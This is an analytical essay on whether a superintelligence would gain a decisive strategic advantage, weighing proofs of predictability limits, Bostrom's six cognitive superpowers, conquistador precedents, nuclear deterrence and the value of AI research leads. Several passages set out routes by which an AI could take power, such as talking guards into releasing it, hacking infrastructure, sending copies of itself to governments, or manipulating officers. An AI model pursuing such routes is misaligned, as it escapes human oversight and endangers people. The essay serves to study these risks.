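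Tests also tend to use tasks that a computer can mark quickly. It may take years to find out whether a business plan was good, so few benchmarks include such questions. The link between scores and useful work was already weak for GPT-4's bar exam result, and it may change as models improve. Handicap chess has the same difficulty on a small scale, because nobody could tell from even a complete record of the bots' blitz games how much people would gain from more time.

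### Proofs of what no system can do

Theory can set upper limits on what a superintelligence could do, whereas trends, as Genewein and colleagues put it, approach superintelligence from below. Fox is confident that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute something that a Turing machine can't. These limits apply even to minds that nobody can imagine, and neither existence proofs nor trends can provide that kind of limit.

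Pinball is a smaller-scale example of theory successfully predicting a limit on any intelligence. The research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, no intelligence can predict its path beyond twelve bounces. The player can still correct the ball's course with the flippers.

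Upper bounds mislead when people apply them too widely. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks called perceptrons could not compute certain functions. For example, a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers don't have that limit, and today's AI systems have many layers, but many readers took the proof to apply to neural networks in general.

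An upper bound can show that a system will never do something, provided that the bound's assumptions fit the system, but not that anything below the bound is achievable.

### Whether a program is superintelligent

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that if some programs have a property of input–output behaviour and others lack it, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

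The reasoning builds on Turing's halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program is superintelligent.
2. Take a superintelligent program A and any other program T.
3. Write a program B that first runs T and, if T ever stops, behaves exactly like A.
4. B is superintelligent if T stops. If T runs forever, B never does anything, so it isn't.
5. The procedure's verdict on B would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

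Fox disputes whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. The theorem doesn't account for how long a program takes, but Fox argues that speed is part of intelligence, since few people would have been impressed by a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. Step 4 of the argument also fails if there is a deadline. If T stops, but only after a billion years, B will be far too slow to count as superintelligent. Fox concludes only that nobody has proved a general procedure impossible. The answer depends on how intelligence is defined, and there is no agreed precise definition.

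The result would matter little in practice even if it held. Fox notes that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but doesn't rule out a correct verdict on a particular one. If the definition lists a thousand problems and gives the program ten years for each, a judge can run the program and check whether it solves them. Such a test might be expensive, and like any examination for people, it would leave some doubt about problems that weren't on the list.

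### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to have proved that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its goals. He argues that a person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

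This is the Deep Blue argument applied to all decisions, and it works only for the set of decisions as a whole. A system can be smarter than us overall and still make many choices that we can foresee. For example, we can predict the best chess program's move when only one is legal, and we already know the best play in noughts and crosses. The proof also considers only a person working unaided. If the program has no random element, someone with a copy could predict its choices without working them out themselves, by running the copy in advance on the same inputs.

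Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance and that people can often foresee a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. He also quotes critics who think more can be predicted. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and argued that its creators' values might tell us what it would do with the matter it reached. Bostrom's forecast depends on the system having the values its creators intended, so, as in the chess example, it requires knowing the system's goal.

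Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe because it is unpredictable, but this follows only if safety requires knowing every action in advance. Chess programs often surprise their users and are still harmless, because they can affect only the game. A system that could act freely in the world would need some other safeguard, such as reliable knowledge of its goals, and Yampolskiy's proof doesn't rule out such a safeguard.

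## Whether greater intelligence gives a decisive strategic advantage

We may be able to predict who will win a contest even when we can't foresee the smarter opponent's moves. People most want to predict whether a superintelligence, or whoever controls it, would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it might have been able to dominate the world by building many more and threatening any country that tried to catch up, but it never tried. He lists reasons why a human organisation might hold back, such as internal disagreements, uncertainty about the result and the losses a war would bring, but an AI system might have none of these reasons.

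### Six cognitive superpowers

Bostrom names six tasks that matter in a struggle for power. He says a system that is good enough at one of them has a *cognitive superpower*. The right-hand column, which is not from Bostrom, lists some of the things each superpower would still depend on.

| Superpower | Use in a contest | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-amplification | Making the system itself more intelligent | Computing power, and improvements left to find |
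| Strategy | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition | Information about the opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning supporters, or talking guards into releasing it | People who will listen |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure | Targets it can reach through a network |
| Technology research | Inventing weapons and surveillance systems | Laboratories, tests and factories |
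| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy equipment and influence | Customers, and some way to hold property |

Self-amplification differs from the other five abilities because a system that could make itself much more intelligent might then acquire the rest. How far this would go depends on whether each improvement would enable enough research to find the next, and nobody has established whether it would.

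Today's AI systems have made the most progress towards hacking and social manipulation. They have found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, and they change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. But overpowering a government would take much more than outdoing a debater, because a government can ignore arguments and send the police.

### What speed, numbers and quality would add

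A fast mind can make many moves for each one its opponent makes, so it would be most dangerous in hacking and negotiation. It would gain little against an opponent that doesn't need to react. Thinking a million times faster wouldn't make it easier to stop a missile crew with sealed orders or to break into a computer without a network connection. Speed would also be less of an advantage against other fast machines, including simple automatic defences that block an intruder without thinking.

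Having many copies helps most against an opponent with many weak points. A large collective could test every computer in a country for weaknesses while running factories and talking to millions of voters. But copies tend to share the same faults, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all. The copies also need chips and electricity. If they run in a few known data centres, an opponent who controls the power supply can stop them all at once.

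A mind of higher quality could surprise its opponents with weapons or plans they had never imagined. The handicap chess matches show that better thinking can make up for missing pieces, but only if the other side makes mistakes, and an opponent with a large enough material advantage can make a few and still win.

Opponents can also protect themselves by acting at random. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses a line of attack by flipping coins in private. If the general picks one of ten routes this way and the defender can guard only one, the defender has a 10 percent chance of guarding the right one. The defender could improve those odds with more soldiers, but greater intelligence would not help until the attackers started to move.

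### The conquistadors as a precedent

Small advantages have sometimes brought enormous power. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the Spanish conquistadors, which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had examined in detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020).

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he held the capital of the Aztec empire, which had ruled several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The Spanish had steel, horses and ocean-going ships, but they came long before the industrial revolution and knew little about the places they invaded. Kokotajlo concluded that a small group whose technology and strategy are better, but not vastly better, can occasionally conquer a large region.

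Historians object that this version leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), rejects the idea that a handful of adventurers won on their own. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, and he lost hundreds of men. He returned with tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples hostile to the Aztecs. By then, smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war.

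The point about allies doesn't help sceptics much, because Cortés won them by exploiting existing hatreds, and an AI that was good at social manipulation might do the same. Disease is a stronger objection, and after readers raised it Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. His third case partly answers this objection, because Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515 in regions whose people already had some resistance to European diseases. But Albuquerque took ports and sea routes and did not conquer the great empires inland.

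Kokotajlo's three examples are also all men who succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same weapons, and only four survived. The conquests are good evidence that a modest advantage can be enough, but they don't show how often it is.

### From a small lead to a monopoly

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) use the same comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs, and they call the result a strategic monopoly. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out how people who hold this view expect a small lead to grow:

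1. AI systems take over most of the research that produces better AI systems.
2. The country that gets there first then improves faster than its rivals, so the gap widens.
3. It uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, and enough interceptors to stop a missile attack.
4. It disarms its rivals at little cost and shuts down their AI programmes.

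Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a lead of only a few months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that fear of a monopoly would lead countries to sabotage each other's AI projects before any of them gained a decisive advantage.

### Power, and opponents who adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor object that power matters, not intelligence. A brilliant strategist without money, soldiers or authority can only give advice. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's effective power depends not only on its cognitive abilities but also on its autonomy, its resources, the decisions people have authorised it to make, and how well it coordinates with others.

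Bostrom's superpowers are a reply to this objection, since each is a way to turn intelligence into power. People may also hand over power without a struggle. A company that finds its AI reliable might let it place orders, then sign contracts, then manage staff. The system would have a great deal of influence, even if it could never have gained that influence against opposition.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders can use AI. For example, a software developer can run an automatic search for flaws and repair them before releasing a program. This works well as long as the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's. If the attacker is far ahead, its AI will find flaws that the developer's search missed.

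Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that one side could keep winning in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They argue that AI developers usually treat the world as fixed, when other people and systems respond to whatever an AI does. In their example, AI booking services make phantom reservations to guarantee their users tables. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and one Friday evening hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty. Trivedi and colleagues call this one-sided optimisation *self-undermining*, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the sooner they change it. They expect the effect to be stronger for more capable systems, which give others more reason to adapt.

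Their paper is about cooperation, but the same thing happens in conflicts. A deception that works once puts everyone on guard. But adapting takes time, and Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can update an AI in days, while institutions need months or years to change. An attacker who can win in a week can do so before its victims adapt. A good strategist would also anticipate opponents' responses and plan for them, so the argument applies mainly to systems that can't.

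### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dismiss, because they let a weak country devastate a strong one without defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, yet is quite secure against invasion by either because of its nuclear forces. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the result. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can win by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. An AI that doubled a country's military strength would help it in the first kind of conflict, but not much in the second.

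Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, discussed the question on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They see three ways to escape nuclear retaliation: destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the communications needed to order a response, or building defences that could stop one.

Submarines make the first of these very difficult. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find them all at the same time. Radar hardly works through seawater, the oceans are getting noisier, and a navy can play recordings of submarines as decoys. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, it would find all ten only about 60 percent of the time. A new detection method might well find either all of them or none, but then a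 single countermeasure could defeat it.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

$$V = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, $D$ is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and $I$ is the loss from the strike itself. In the next table, $D = 100$ and $I = 1$.

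| Chance of preventing retaliation | Smallest prize worth attacking for |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 60% | 68 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting without making it certain to work. But a leader would have to trust the estimate. Fearon points out that the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with 100 percent certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

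*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the formula to contrast nuclear standoffs with the race to build human-level AI. In its model, the winner of the race dominates completely, so the loser can't retaliate. Fearon rejects that assumption, and without it the paper's conclusion that deterrence fails doesn't follow.

Fearon also has answers to the other two ways of escaping retaliation. Countries can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities instead. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, it could keep them in a large lake at home. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though he says nuclear weapons might not be among our five biggest problems then. Experiments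 on persuasion have not shown anything close to such an ability.

This reflects a disagreement about how to discuss abilities nobody has seen. Fearon argues that if we assume AI can do anything physics permits, there is no limit to the threats we can imagine and no way to plan for them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right about that, but the size of the risk remains unknown.

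Researchers also disagree about whether AI would help the attacker or the defender. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make submarines and missiles much easier to locate and that autonomous weapons could destroy command centres very quickly. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist thinks AI may be at least as useful for deceiving an enemy as for finding its weapons. If so, AI would make weapons harder to find, and deterrence would hold.

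Much depends on timing, because new submarines and hidden bombs take time to prepare. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could put deterrence at risk, and Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress could change her conclusion. The US Navy had a temporary advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so tracking its submarines was never enough for a safe first strike.

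Even if deterrence holds, it protects only what a country would risk nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect a country with much better AI to win wars like this, where its nuclear rivals' survival isn't at stake. If the United States lost the AI race, they think it could still defend its territory but could no longer police the world. Countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally would be worse off. Such an advantage would be enormous but would fall short of Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

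### What a four-month lead is worth

The larger a leader's lead, the more it could do before its rivals responded. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2026, the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. The median stay in the top position was about seven weeks.

Suppose research goes ten times as fast once AI systems reach a certain level, and one country reaches that level four months before its rival. The leader then makes 40 months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, before the rival reaches it. The table also shows how other conditions would change the lead.

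| | No speed-up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month lead | 4 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| Seven-week lead | 1.6 months | 4.8 months | 16 months |
| Four months, halved by copying | 2 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Rival steals the model and runs it half a month later | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| Four months, but half the work is building and testing | 4 months | 6 months | 7.3 months |

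A tenfold speed-up could turn an ordinary commercial lead of four months into the equivalent of forty months of progress at the earlier pace, roughly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

Rivals can shorten the lead by studying released products, training their own models on those products' outputs, or hiring the leader's staff. Theft could shorten it further, and Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But a thief needs enough chips to use what it has stolen. If the leader's chips make research ten times faster and the thief's only five times faster, the gap grows again by five months of normal progress every month.

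The last row applies Amdahl's law to weapons. Fearon stresses that a brilliant design still needs factories, production processes and trained soldiers. If that work takes half the time and AI can't speed it up, making research ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. Cyberattacks need no factories, so the leader might be 40 months ahead in hacking but only seven months ahead in missiles.

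These figures measure how far ahead the leader is, not how long it has each invention to itself. If the rival's research speeds up just as much once it reaches the same level, the rival will match each of the leader's inventions four months later, however large the speed-up. Four months is a long time for a cyberattack but a short time for a conquest, which took even Cortés two years. If research kept accelerating, though, the same four months would give the leader a growing advantage.

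Two leads of the same size can also differ in value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the gap between two countries and the advantage of winning as separate variables. The second ranges from 0 (no special advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Epoch's figures give some evidence about the gap, while the dispute over nuclear deterrence is mostly about the advantage of winning.

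### A state, an AI, or nobody

Arguments about dominance often conflate a state that uses AI to control others, an AI system that takes control for itself, and serious harm in which nobody ends up in control.

A state can dominate through AI only if the AI keeps doing what it's told. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect the leading country to rule differ from those who expect humanity to lose control mainly in whether they think the AI will keep obeying. They add that the winning state might not remain stable, and that power could end up with a few officials or executives who controlled the system.

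Unlike a state, an AI that acted for itself would start with no territory or army, and it would run on machines that people own. But it would also have no cities to lose, so a threat to destroy cities might not deter it. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his case for deterrence applies only to states. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion that such a system could send copies of itself to governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world. Cortés made a similar alliance with Tlaxcala.

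Evidence about how AI models behave under nuclear threats is limited. In 21 simulated crises described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), one model's use of tactical nuclear weapons led the opposing model to de-escalate in only 4 of 28 cases. However, neither model had anything real to lose, so the result may reflect how models play games more than how they would act if their own survival were at stake.

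To take power, an AI would also have to outmanoeuvre people who were trying to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki call this *strategic competence*: the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, and change plans when the first attempt fails. They rightly treat it as separate from technical skill. Human opponents, unlike mathematical problems, can respond when they discover an attack, for example by changing their passwords, cutting the power or feeding the attacker false information. Excellent results in mathematics and programming therefore don't establish that a system could win such a contest. Mathematicians have proved that the best possible policies in some simplified models tend to gain power or keep options open, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that real AI systems may not learn those policies.

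Games against people provide some direct evidence. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It finished in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game in an online league. This result shows strategic competence, but the rules fixed what everyone could do, and the other players couldn't switch Cicero off. A better test would last for months and pit an AI against people who knew it was working against them and could change their defences.

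Serious harm requires much less than dominance. Fearon's main worry is that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons. A thousand such groups could do terrible damage without any of them becoming dominant. In another chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting gets out of control before people understand what is happening. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a disaster on this scale is not the same as extinction or a permanent loss of human control, each of which would need its own explanation.

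Belief in a decisive advantage could also cause harm, even if it were false. A country that thought its rival was about to gain such an advantage might bomb the rival's data centres. It might also set its own missiles to launch automatically, which Goldstein and Salib warn would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war. In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries find it easier to agree on a pause when winning brings a smaller advantage. If governments overestimate that advantage, they may reject a pause that would have benefited them, or go to war over an advantage that no country could have gained.
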